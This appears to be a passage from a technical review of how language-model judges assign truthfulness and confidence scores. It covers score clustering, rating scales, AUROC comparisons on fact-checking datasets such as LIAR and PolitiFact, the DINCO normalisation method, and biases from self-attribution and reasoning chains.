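The task may explain some of this restraint, since a long analysis of satellite images gives more reasons for doubt than a trivia question. But all twelve models had the same task, so the differences between them come from the models. Giving fewer high scores did not guarantee better discrimination. Haiku 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.70 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.67, while GPT-6.1 Terra reached 0.85 with 36.5% of its runs at 0.9 or more.

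Other recent models still give numbers mostly near the top of the scale. In Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 41 questions about financial documents three times each and stated its confidence in a JSON field. When its folder held only the relevant documents, all 123 confidences were between 90 and 100, and 83% of the answers were marked correct. That percentage is a low estimate, because an audit found that the marking program rejected some correct answers over details such as date formats. Claude Fable 5 gave 26 of its 123 confidences below 90.

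### Repeated runs and ties

When judges rate other models' writing, their scores also cluster near the top of the scale, and a judge can give the same response different scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), twelve judges rated the quality of responses to 5,000 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected response. Each judge rated every response ten times at temperature 0.7, seeing one response at a time.

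For the most consistent judges, 70% to 80% of ratings matched the most common rating for the same response, compared with 40% to 50% for the least consistent. At temperature 0, a judge would give the same rating far more often, but only by hiding the uncertainty in its ratings, so Girrbach and colleagues recommend expected scores instead.

Rewording the prompt also changes the number. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with equivalent prompts, the values changed by 4 to 8 points on average. With a cut-off of 80, 4% to 9% of decisions flipped. A cut-off close to a value the judge gives often is especially sensitive to rewording, because many items can cross it together.

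The scores were just as compressed. Two of the largest judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, which left little room to score the preferred responses higher and led to many ties. The table shows how often a judge scored the preferred response higher, the same or lower. The last column counts each tie as half a win, as AUROC does.

| Judge | Scale | Higher | Tied | Lower | Ties as half |
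| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% | 61.0% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |

The finer scale reduced ties for all three judges but improved the ranking only for Llama. InternLM had half as many ties on the 1-to-10 scale, but the newly separated pairs were as likely to be in the wrong order as the right one.

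Some of these ties are reasonable, because two responses to the same prompt may be almost equally good. A true claim and a false one usually differ more clearly, so a truthfulness judge may produce fewer ties.

### Does another scale help?

Dai and Wang also changed the scale while keeping the questions the same. They judged the results mainly by meta-d', a measure from the psychology of confidence. One picks a cut-off, calls every confidence above it high, and compares right answers with wrong ones:

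meta-d' = z(share of right answers with high confidence) − z(share of wrong answers with high confidence)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Meta-d' is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness. GPT-5.2's value of 1.84 would result if 82% of its right answers and 18% of its wrong ones had high confidence.

All seven models (the original six and an older Llama) had their highest meta-d' on the 0-to-20 scale. The average was 1.59 on that scale, compared with 1.34 on 0 to 5, 1.45 on 0 to 10, 1.49 on 0 to 50 and 1.51 on 0 to 100. The 0-to-20 scale still did better than 0 to 100 at higher temperatures for the two models tested, and under two other prompts for GPT-5.2.

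However, the gain is small. Moving from 1.51 to 1.59 is like raising the share of right answers given high confidence from 77.5% to 78.7% and lowering the share of wrong ones from 22.5% to 21.3%. The gain may also depend on the cut-off for high confidence, which Dai and Wang place 90% or 95% of the way up each scale. On a 0-to-10 scale, only a 10 exceeds the 90% mark, while on a 0-to-20 scale both 19 and 20 do, so the same confidence can count as high on one scale and not on the other. AUROC would avoid this problem, but the paper reports it only for the standard scale.

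The cut-off matters even more in their test of raised lower bounds. They told the models that 20, 40 or 60 meant no confidence and that 100 still meant certainty. A minimum of 20 made little difference, but a minimum of 60 lowered GPT-5.2's meta-d' from 1.84 to 1.38. Models did not spread their answers over the new range. On the 60-to-100 scale, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers covered only 3.1% of the range, or little more than one point. A model that keeps answering 95 on that scale expresses less confidence than before, because 95 is only 87.5% of the way from 60 to 100. That puts it below the 90% cut-off, which could account for part of the drop in meta-d'.

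Judges strongly prefer round numbers, even on scales with irregular endpoints. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 permitted values are multiples of five, yet they made up 58% to 68% of replies. Between 9% and 21% of replies fell well outside the range. Even lowering the maximum from 100 to 97 slightly reduced meta-d' for every model.

Comparisons with human ratings favour other scales. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students rate 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement between the models and the students with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. For the TruthfulQA items, the figures were 0.565, 0.404 and 0.476, in the same order. Of these scale tests,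 the TruthfulQA comparison comes closest to testing truthfulness, but it used 25 items and the students' opinions instead of an answer key.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found a slight advantage for finer scales. Ten recent models rated the sentiment or toxicity of sentences and returned JSON scores. After conversion to a 1-to-7 scale, their average distance from the human ratings was 0.44 points with the 0-to-1 and 0-to-100 scales and 0.55 with two seven-point scales. The seven-point scales were at a disadvantage because the human ratings were averages over 10 or 15 people, which a judge limited to seven whole numbers can't match exactly. The best judge also depended on the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but eighth to tenth on 0 to 100.

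These studies give no general reason to abandon the 0-to-100 scale for truthfulness scores. Someone with a few hundred labelled claims can use AUROC to compare it with a 0-to-20 scale, and should do so with the model that will do the judging.

### Why the numbers bunch

One explanation is that judges learned these preferences from their training text. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found that 50, 95 and 100 are especially common percentages in the Pile, a large collection of training text. Phrases such as "95% confidence interval" may contribute, and people often write "100%" loosely. Judges still preferred round numbers on the irregular scales, where the range gave no reason to, which supports this explanation for round numbers.

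Models do not simply copy how often each number occurs in text, though. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared models' confidences with the percentages in RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. The confidence models gave most often, 95%, was rare there. RACE represents a model's training data poorly, but the paper also examined phrases such as "X% sure" on Reddit and suggested that models imitate the way people exaggerate their certainty.

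Dai and Wang also examined token probabilities in two models. On the 0-to-100 scale, more than 92% of the probability they examined went to multiples of five. This confirms that the preference is present before the software picks a token, but it can't show where the preference came from.

Training on human preferences could explain why the numbers are high as well as round. Developers train models with the help of reward models, which predict which responses people will prefer. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, reward models tend to score plain statements higher than hedged ones, so a model trained this way could learn to sound sure. A direct test would compare the same model's confidences before and after preference training. Cacioli's study included a Llama 3 model without instruction training, but that model did not state any confidence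 when prompted to continue a text.

Easy questions explain part of the pattern, because a model that is nearly always right should nearly always write a high number. In the satellite tests by Zhang and colleagues, all twelve models were less confident on the harder questions, which required them to map changes from images. But Gemini 3 Flash's average confidence fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, while its accuracy fell from 92% to 66%. The small models in Cacioli's test got only 59% to 76% of the trivia questions right, too few to justify writing 95 or more nine times out of ten.

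The format of the reply matters too. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it answered with a number, usually by choosing 5, the value for "certain". The questions were equally hard in both formats, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

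### The low end of a truthfulness scale

A model normally gives the answer it rates most likely, so its confidence in that answer tends to be high. A truthfulness judge does not choose the claim it scores, so 95% confidence in its verdict can mean a score of 95 if the verdict is "true" or 5 if it is "false". The tendency to report nearly all confidences near 95 could therefore split truthfulness scores into two groups, one near each end of the scale.

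A judge whose scores fall into two groups can still separate true claims from false ones well. If it gives 95 to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and 5 to the rest, the formula above gives an AUROC of 0.90. Using so few values does leave many claims tied and limit where an analyst can put a cut-off. A high share of scores near 100 also means little unless we know how many of the claims are true.

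Published work on truthfulness scores rarely reports their full distribution, but essay grading shows that a judge's scores can cluster away from the top of the scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded answers to Thai bar-exam questions on a scale that allowed half points. All 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written justifications were coherent. It was in effect passing or failing each essay, without using the scores in between for borderline ones.

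The many scores of exactly 50 in the chatbot study described earlier suggest that truthfulness scores may also cluster in the middle. On a scale of confidence in a two-way verdict, 50 has little use except to mark a guess, so tests of stated confidence can't show how often a judge will give 50 when rating truthfulness.

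## How well the scores separate true claims from false ones

Judges are good at separating clearly true claims from clearly false ones, especially when they can look up evidence. They do much worse when they rate short political statements from memory. GPT-4's scores for such statements in 2023 had an AUROC of roughly 0.7, while a search-enabled judge reached 0.91 on news articles in 2025. The two tests also used different models, claims and answer keys, so search may explain only part of the gap.

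### Political statements rated from memory

Pelrine and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 1,267 statements in LIAR's test set and asked it to answer with only a number. GPT-4 saw only the words of each statement, without the speaker or the date. The researchers split PolitiFact's six grades down the middle, giving 553 false statements ("pants on fire", "false" or "barely true") and 714 true ones ("half true", "mostly true" or "true"). A judge that always answered "true" would be right 56.4% of the time.

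GPT-4 gave no number for 69 statements. One researcher read all 69 and concluded that nobody could check them as written. Some were headings, such as "On redistricting", and others depended on an unnamed speaker, such as "I said no to these big bank bailouts". The researchers gave each of the 69 a random label so that the results still covered the whole test set.

With a cutoff of 50, GPT-4 was right 64.9% of the time. The paper also reports a weighted F1 of 60.9%. F1 combines two shares: how many of the statements a judge puts in a class belong there, and how many of the statements in that class it finds. Together, the accuracy and F1 figures imply that GPT-4 accepted about 91% of the true statements but also about 69% of the false ones.

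The researchers then looked for a better cutoff on a separate set of 1,284 statements, and 71 gave the highest F1. On the test set, this cutoff raised accuracy to 68.2%, or 69.4% without the refused statements. The statements that GPT-4 scored between 50 and 71 must therefore have been false more often than true by PolitiFact's labels, which means GPT-4 was more generous than PolitiFact. Merging six grades into two doesn't explain this, because evenly spaced grades would sit at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, with the line between false and true at 50.

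Setting the cutoff above 50 matters more than setting it at exactly 71. When Pelrine and colleagues repeated the test ten times at each of three temperatures, the best cutoff for the test set was 62, 66 or 67, and using 71 instead lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The cutoff doesn't carry over to other models, though. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, did best with a cutoff of 50 and was right 67.3% of the time.

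The paper gives no AUROC for these scores. Joining the two cut-offs with straight lines gives a curve with an area of about 0.7, and the full curve may enclose somewhat more. Some of this ability to separate true claims from false ones may come from the claims' wording instead of learned facts. ConvBERT, a far smaller model that the researchers trained on LIAR's labelled statements, was right 66.7% of the time, although it can't have stored many of the facts involved.

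Scores for the same statement usually varied little between runs. At temperature 0, the standard deviation over ten runs averaged 2.2 points. But five statements each received scores more than 50 points apart, and at least one received both 0 and 100.

### Missing context and scores of 50

Pelrine and colleagues also collected 1,957 newer PolitiFact statements, nearly all from after GPT-4's main training data ended. Three people sorted the statements by whether a reader would have enough context to check them. The table shows GPT-4's results with 50 as the cutoff between true and false. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for true statements and the F1 for false ones, so both classes count equally.

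| Statements | Number | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Accuracy without scores of 49 to 51 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enough context | 927 | 82.9% | 61.5% | 90.6% |
| Important context missing | 581 | 64.6% | 61.1% | 72.9% |
| Impossible to check | 449 | 56.1% | 49.9% | 69.9% |
| All | 1,957 | 71.3% | 60.5% | 81.1% |

Accuracy falls steeply with less context, but macro F1 is almost the same in the first two rows. Much of the accuracy difference between those rows may therefore come from a different mix of true and false statements. Accuracy and macro F1 both drop clearly only for the statements that nobody could check.

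Accuracy is a poor measure on this dataset because about 85% of the statements are false. A judge that always answered "false" would beat GPT-4's 71.3%. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the proportion of statements that are true.

GPT-4's truthfulness scores piled up in the middle of the scale. In the last column, removing scores of 49 to 51 raised overall accuracy from 71.3% to 81.1%. Even if every removed score had led to a wrong verdict, that increase would require removing at least 230 statements, or about 12% of the total.

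GPT-4 was less reliable when it gave a score of 50, so an analyst could send those claims to a person instead of labeling them true or false. An explicit option to abstain had a larger effect. When the prompt allowed 0, 1 or 0.5 for "uncertain", GPT-4 was right on 92.3% of the statements it scored 0 or 1, but it chose 0.5 for the other 906, nearly half the total.

### News articles rated with web search

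The strongest published result for a 0-to-100 judge comes from Lin and colleagues' test on 207 news articles that a Facebook algorithm had flagged for fact-checking. Three fact-checkers had classed each article as true, mixed or false, or said that they couldn't tell, and had also rated it on seven scales. The judge, Perplexity's search-enabled Sonar Pro, rated every article three times. The researchers averaged its ratings and measured how well the average separated articles whose verdict was "true" from the rest.

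| Articles | Number | AUROC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-checkers unanimous | 114 | 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Fact-checkers divided | 93 | 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.89 |
| All | 207 | 0.91 | 0.87 to 0.94 |

The lower figure for divided articles may reflect errors in the labels as much as errors by the judge. If half the articles are true, half are false, and one label in five is wrong in each class, a judge that ranked every true article above every false one would have an AUROC of only 0.80 against those labels. When three professionals disagree about an article, their majority verdict could quite possibly be wrong that often.

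The judge's average rating correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of the three fact-checkers, who correlated at 0.62 with each other. This comparison overstates the judge's advantage, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the three as well as they agreed with each other would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. Lin and colleagues also compared the judge with one fact-checker at a time and found a correlation of 0.69, still above 0.62. In both comparisons, the judge agreed with the fact-checkers slightly better than another professional would, which is still a strong result.

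Each article's score was an average of three ratings, but this is only a minor concern when extending the result to other uses of a judge. The three ratings were nearly identical, so a single rating would probably have done almost as well.

The choice of whole articles matters more. An article has a publisher, a style and many separate facts, and a judge may recognise an unreliable outlet without checking the story. A single sentence from a politician or a chatbot offers fewer such clues. The articles had also been public for several years when Sonar Pro rated them, so its searches may have found fact-checks of the same stories, which may not exist yet for a new claim.

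The cutoff between true and false also differed. Lin and colleagues grouped "mixed" articles with the false ones, whereas studies using LIAR usually group "half true" claims with the true ones. A judge that gives 50 to half-true material would appear to score it too high under the first rule and too low under the second.

Lin and colleagues validated Sonar Pro, but they used another Perplexity model, Sonar Huge, to score the messages in their US election experiment. Those messages were persuasive paragraphs, unlike the material used in the validation, and the printed examples show that the score sometimes covered more than accuracy. One paragraph about Donald Trump received 90, and the judge's suggestions for improvement included a more comprehensive view of his economic record. Leaving something out may make a paragraph misleading without making any statement in it false.

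The researchers did check the messages themselves, by showing 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans a sample of 80 AI statements with the judge's evaluations. For every statement, participants on average agreed with the evaluation. But they could see the judge's verdict and may have deferred to it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same verdicts independently.

Human disagreement also limits results on social media posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) describes a study by Renault and colleagues in which three fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users had asked chatbots to verify. Grok-3, the assistant built into X, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. However good a judge is, it can hardly agree with a single fact-checker much more often than that.

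Comparing one model with another gets around the shortage of fact-checkers, but two models can agree because they relied on the same mistaken source, so their agreement can't replace an answer key. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of Grok's verdicts from their own data. Among the posts it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

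### Memory and evidence

Good evidence greatly improves verdicts, although the largest gains come from tests in which the evidence included the answer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* compared 15 models on thousands of PolitiFact claims. The models had to choose PolitiFact's exact grade or answer that they lacked information. Standard models relying only on their training reached a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3 over the six grades.

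Choosing among six grades is much harder than separating true from false, since answering "mostly true" when the correct grade is "true" counts as an error. When Pelrine and colleagues divided GPT-4's 0-to-100 scores on LIAR into six equal bands, GPT-4 was right 28.1% of the time, compared with 64.9% for two bands.

In the 15-model study, the models then received summaries of PolitiFact articles, and the best standard model reached 0.90. The same setup had scored 0.27 without the summaries, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first six results 98% of the time. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can find the matching article and copy its verdict. That is useful for repeated rumours that fact-checkers have already dealt with, but it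 reveals little about how well models judge new claims.

Web search gave GPT-4o a similar advantage, raising its macro F1 by 0.50. GPT-4o linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its fact-checks. Google's models did worse with search than without it, and they almost never gave a link. Users who pay for a search-enabled judge may want to check that it cites sources.

An experiment by Pelrine and colleagues better separates the effect of evidence from the effect of seeing the answer. They gave GPT-4 the PolitiFact article for each of their newer statements and asked for a two-way verdict. The August 2023 version of GPT-4 had a macro F1 of 98.6% with the complete article and 90.7% with the final verdict removed. The version that had scored 60.5% from memory reached 78.7% with the article minus its verdict. Even without the verdict, the article made the task easier, because a professional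 had already found the relevant facts and explained what was wrong with the claim.

Judges make mistakes even when they are given the evidence. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a commercial checking system from their own company, Genstrata, on 29,320 claims, each paired with a document. The system had to decide whether the document supported the claim, which is a narrower question than whether the claim is true. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best published systems. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught. Across the eleven datasets, it ranged from 60.0% to 90.6%.

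Two of the system's models gave a probability for every claim. With a cutoff of 0.5, each accepted about 89% of the supported claims but rejected only about 67% of the unsupported ones. If each probability is reduced to a yes or no at that cutoff, the formula in the previous section gives an AUROC of 0.78. The full probabilities could give a higher one. Both models were lenient, as GPT-4 had been on LIAR, but a third, general-purpose model was stricter than both.

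### New events and other languages

In the largest test, judges without search did better on claims made after their training data ended than on earlier ones, the opposite of what one would expect. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) asked five models for true-or-false verdicts on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was right on 72.6% of claims from before its training cut-off and 80.5% of later ones. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 66.1% and 79.8%.

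This doesn't mean that the models had information about later events, although developers may have added newer data after the official cut-off. A recent claim may concern an old event, and the mix of claims may also have changed. Fact-checkers publish few favourable verdicts. Wack and Warren cite a count in which "true" and "mostly true" made up 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of those from Snopes, another fact-checking site. If the later claims were more often false, a model that tended to answer "false" would do better on them without any new information. An AUROC for each period would show whether this explains the result, but computing one requires scores, not just true-or-false verdicts.

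GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of the five models, 73.3% on the claims it judged, but it refused to give a verdict on 43% of claims. It therefore judged only about 42% of all the claims correctly, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5, which answered more often. If a prompt made GPT-4o score the claims it refused, its accuracy would probably fall.

All five models judged claims worded as opinions more accurately than claims stated as facts. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 78.8% of claims worded as opinions and 64.8% of those stated as facts. Saju and colleagues suggest that models respond to tone and plausibility, which would help more with opinionated claims than with specific facts. Differences in the share of false claims could also contribute to the gap.

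Error rates also varied widely by language. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 12.5% of Dutch claims and 17.1% of German ones, but on 46% of Arabic and 49.9% of Serbian ones. The claims came from different fact-checkers in each language, so some of this gap may be due to differences in the claims rather than the language.

Pelrine and colleagues had two native speakers translate the newer PolitiFact statements into French, but left the prompt in English. GPT-4's macro F1 fell from 60.5% on the English statements to 57.5% on the French ones, and it refused to score 107 statements in French, compared with one in English. Translation may also have changed the meaning of some phrases. For example, "the president" suggests the American president in English and the French president in French.

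### Signals that the judge does not write

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested several signals on the same true and false statements in eight languages. They used 6,085 short factual statements per language and 12 pairs of open models, with and without instruction training, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One signal was the probability of answering "true", divided by the total for "true" and "false". Their own method never asks for a verdict. It compares how likely the model would be to write the claim after a phrase such as "The following statement is factually true" with how likely it would be after the opposite phrase:

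evidence = (log P(claim, after the "true" phrase) − log P(claim, after the "false" phrase)) ÷ number of tokens in the claim

probability of truth = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−evidence))

Anything that makes a claim likely or unlikely under both phrases, such as a rare name, largely cancels out. Srey and colleagues average the evidence over five pairs of phrases. The table shows results for five of the eight languages, averaged over models.

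| Language | AUROC, "true" against "false" | AUROC, comparison of phrases | ECE, comparison of phrases | Brier score, comparison of phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.744 | 0.778 | 0.158 | 0.231 |
| Spanish | 0.720 | 0.731 | 0.140 | 0.238 |
| German | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.121 | 0.240 |
| Thai | 0.628 | 0.601 | 0.064 | 0.246 |
| Hindi | 0.640 | 0.581 | 0.060 | 0.248 |

The statements are translations of one another, so the weak results in Hindi and Thai can't come from a different selection of claims. The method has its lowest ECE in Hindi, even though it is worst there at separating true claims from false ones, because its probabilities stay close to one half. The Brier score reflects this weakness, since it is close to the 0.25 that a judge would get by always writing 50.

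A model's scores may separate true claims from false ones less well in Hindi than in English partly because of how the model uses its knowledge when it reads Hindi. Srey and colleagues trained a model with about 4 billion parameters to give Hindi claims the same evidence values as their English translations, without telling it which claims were true. Its AUROC on new Hindi claims rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English.

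The experiment included no written scores to compare with these signals, and its results from small open models are weak evidence about the best current judges. The AUROC of the phrase comparison fell from 0.736 for models without instruction training to 0.652 for instruction-trained models in a chat format. Training a model to follow instructions may therefore make information about what is true harder to recover from its probabilities, which matters for anyone who uses a chat model as a judge.

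Other studies include confidence scores that models write as numbers, with mixed results. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) compared methods of estimating confidence on eight models and found that probes trained on hidden states were the most reliable, both for checking facts and for answering questions. The paper predicted that the gap between probes and written confidence would narrow as models improved.

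On the trivia questions described earlier, Meyer and colleagues compared each model's written confidence in its answer with the probability it gave afterwards that the answer was true, and neither measure was consistently better. Written confidence had the higher AUROC for DeepSeek (0.956, against 0.920 for the later probability), but the later probability had the higher AUROC for Claude Sonnet (0.959, against 0.937). The models gave so few wrong answers that a different score for a single wrong answer could erase either gap.

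Written confidence did worse in a test at Indeed, where Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check texts against source documents. It was the best of three signals on only one check, which looked for texts that promised too much. Their method based on the judge's analysis did best on all three checks that required comparing facts with a source. These results, too, show how well the signals separate right verdicts from wrong ones, not true claims from false ones.

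## Why some false claims receive high scores

GPT-4 accepted about 69% of the false statements in LIAR. A judge can make such mistakes because its information is wrong, but researchers have also found conditions that raise scores regardless of whether the claim is true. Scores can rise when the judge has little information about the subject, or when the claim resembles the judge's own earlier answer, comes with a fluent argument, or was written by a more capable model to deceive. Some of the experiments used written scores, while others used token probabilities or yes-or-no verdicts, and an effect on verdicts may not be as large for scores.

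### Claims the judge knows little about

A judge with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60 to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate call, 60 to the claim that he was born in 1990. The claims can't both be true, so the two scores, read as probabilities, should total at most 100. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use this example to explain suggestibility, the tendency of a model with little information to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. The tendency is partly reasonable, because claims that people state are somewhat more likely to be true.

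To test the idea, they had Qwen3-8B answer 1,000 trivia questions and then rate its answer and several alternatives, one at a time. Each rating was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. The ratings for a question tended to add up to more when the model's answer was wrong, as one would expect if it accepted more alternatives on subjects it knew less about.

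Their method, DINCO (short for "distractor-normalized coherence"), uses this total to correct the score. The judge scores a claim and several incompatible alternatives in separate calls, and a program then computes, with scores as fractions:

normalised score = score of the claim ÷ the larger of 1 and the total score of the claim and its rivals

The formula assumes that suggestibility multiplies all the scores on one subject by roughly the same factor. If exactly one of the rival claims is true, their real probabilities add up to 1, so the total of the inflated scores equals that factor.

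Suppose a claim and its four rivals all score 80. As fractions, the scores total 4.0, so the claim's normalised score is 0.8 ÷ 4.0, or 20 out of 100, which is right for a judge that can't choose among five possibilities. If the rivals score only 5 each, the total is 1.0 and the claim's score stays at 80. The divisor is never less than 1, which matters when every score is low. If a claim scores 30 and its four rivals score 5 each, the total is 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 would double the claim's score to 60, even though the true answer may be missing from the list.

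Each claim has to be scored in a separate call, because a model that sees all five at once can use arithmetic to make its scores add up to 100, which hides the inconsistency the method relies on.

The rivals also have to be incompatible with the claim and different from each other, so a second model, which detects whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, weights each rival. If two of the four rivals in the example mean the same thing, each counts half, so the total falls to 3.2 and the normalised score rises to 25. On the trivia questions, normalising with these weights lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.240 to 0.171, while normalising without them raised it to 0.358.

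Full DINCO averages the normalised score with a second estimate, the share of the model's repeated answers that match the one it is rating. The table shows average results on the trivia questions for four small open models that wrote their confidence as a percentage.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written confidence | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Normalised by rivals | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Full DINCO | 0.11 | 0.83 |

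The main tests used token probabilities and compared DINCO with other ways of estimating confidence. DINCO's ECE was lower than the best alternative's by 0.099 on the trivia questions, 0.092 on a harder set of factual questions called SimpleQA, and 0.055 on claims from biographies the models had written.

The biography test comes closest to truthfulness scoring, because the prompt shows one claim about a person and asks how likely it is to be correct. When the models wrote their confidence as percentages, dividing by the rivals' total lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.65 to 0.74 for Gemma 3 4B, so this step alone doesn't reliably improve discrimination. Full DINCO reached 0.78 for Qwen3-8B and 0.81 for Gemma 3 4B. But it did poorly when GPT-4.1 wrote percentages for its SimpleQA answers, with an AUROC of 0.605, compared with 0.750 from counting how often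 GPT-4.1 repeated an answer.

DINCO can't correct a misconception when the judge's scores are consistent with it. If a judge gave a high score to the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and a low score to its denial, the total would stay near 1 and the claim's score would hardly change. The method also needs a list of rival claims, which is easy to write for a birth year but hard for a claim such as "The reform hurt workers". An analyst could use the denial as the only rival, as in Imel and Qi's test. A claim that scores 90 and whose denial scores 45 would then drop to 67.

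### Claims that look like the judge's own

Models report higher confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears in a user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They placed each of a question's four options either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. The models hadn't chosen the answers that appeared as their own, so the effect comes from how the conversation presents an answer, not from the model having worked it out.

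The models' written percentages averaged 18.1 points higher for answers presented as their own. The gap was 15.8 points for the probability of the word "true" and 26.8 points for verbal labels, which the researchers converted to numbers. The "up to 26%" in the abstract by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore matches the gap for verbal labels. The gap in written percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3-30B, and was 11.2 for GPT-5.2.

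Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own reply as one it must have had reason to give. The wording of the prompts may also contribute, because one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". A tendency to please the user would not explain the result, because the models would then have favoured the user's answers.

The remedy is to move the answer into the user's message before asking for a score. On MMLU this lowered the ECE for written percentages by 0.179 on average. Part of that improvement arose because three of every four answers in the test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered the scores would have helped. The researchers measured calibration and average confidence but not AUROC, so the new scores may not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

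The reframed scores were still too high. Only one of the four options can be correct, so their scores should add up to 100. Depending on the type of score, the average total was between 135 and 243 when the answers came from the user, and between 198 and 315 when they appeared as the model's own.

Most fact-checking prompts already put the claim in the user's message. Whether the claim is the chatbot's own matters more when someone asks it to rate a statement it made earlier in the same conversation. Pasting the statement into a new conversation avoids the problem.

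### Claims that come with an argument

A wrong answer can look more convincing when the judge sees the reasoning behind it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) showed ten judges either an answer alone or an answer with the step-by-step reasoning of the model that wrote it. Instead of giving scores, the judges replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning of their own.

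Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and got 23.2% right. When the same model judged these answers, it accepted 57.8% of them without seeing the reasoning and 88.0% after seeing it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the share fell from 43.0% to 18.8%. The table shows wrong and right answers separately, and its last column gives the AUROC of the verdicts, calculated with the earlier two-value formula. Each cell gives the figure for the answer alone, then the figure for the answer with reasoning.

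| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | AUROC of the verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 0.81 → 0.74 |

Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, which Tu and colleagues take as a sign that strong judges can make good use of reasoning. But more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its accuracy simply by rejecting more answers. Claude rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also 44% of the right ones. Verdicts show a judge's behaviour at only one cut-off, whereas numerical scores would show whether Claude had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or merely stricter.

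Reasoning can mislead a weak judge, as it did on a question about a woman in the video for the Green Day song "21 Guns". Qwen3-8B's reasoning first placed the song on the wrong album, then produced a wrong name and several supporting details about her. The details were consistent with each other, so a judge that didn't already know the answer had little reason to object.

Strong judges made the same mistake when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which got 46.4% of the questions right. When the judges could see that reasoning, GPT-4o's acceptance of DeepSeek's wrong answers rose from 17% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong.

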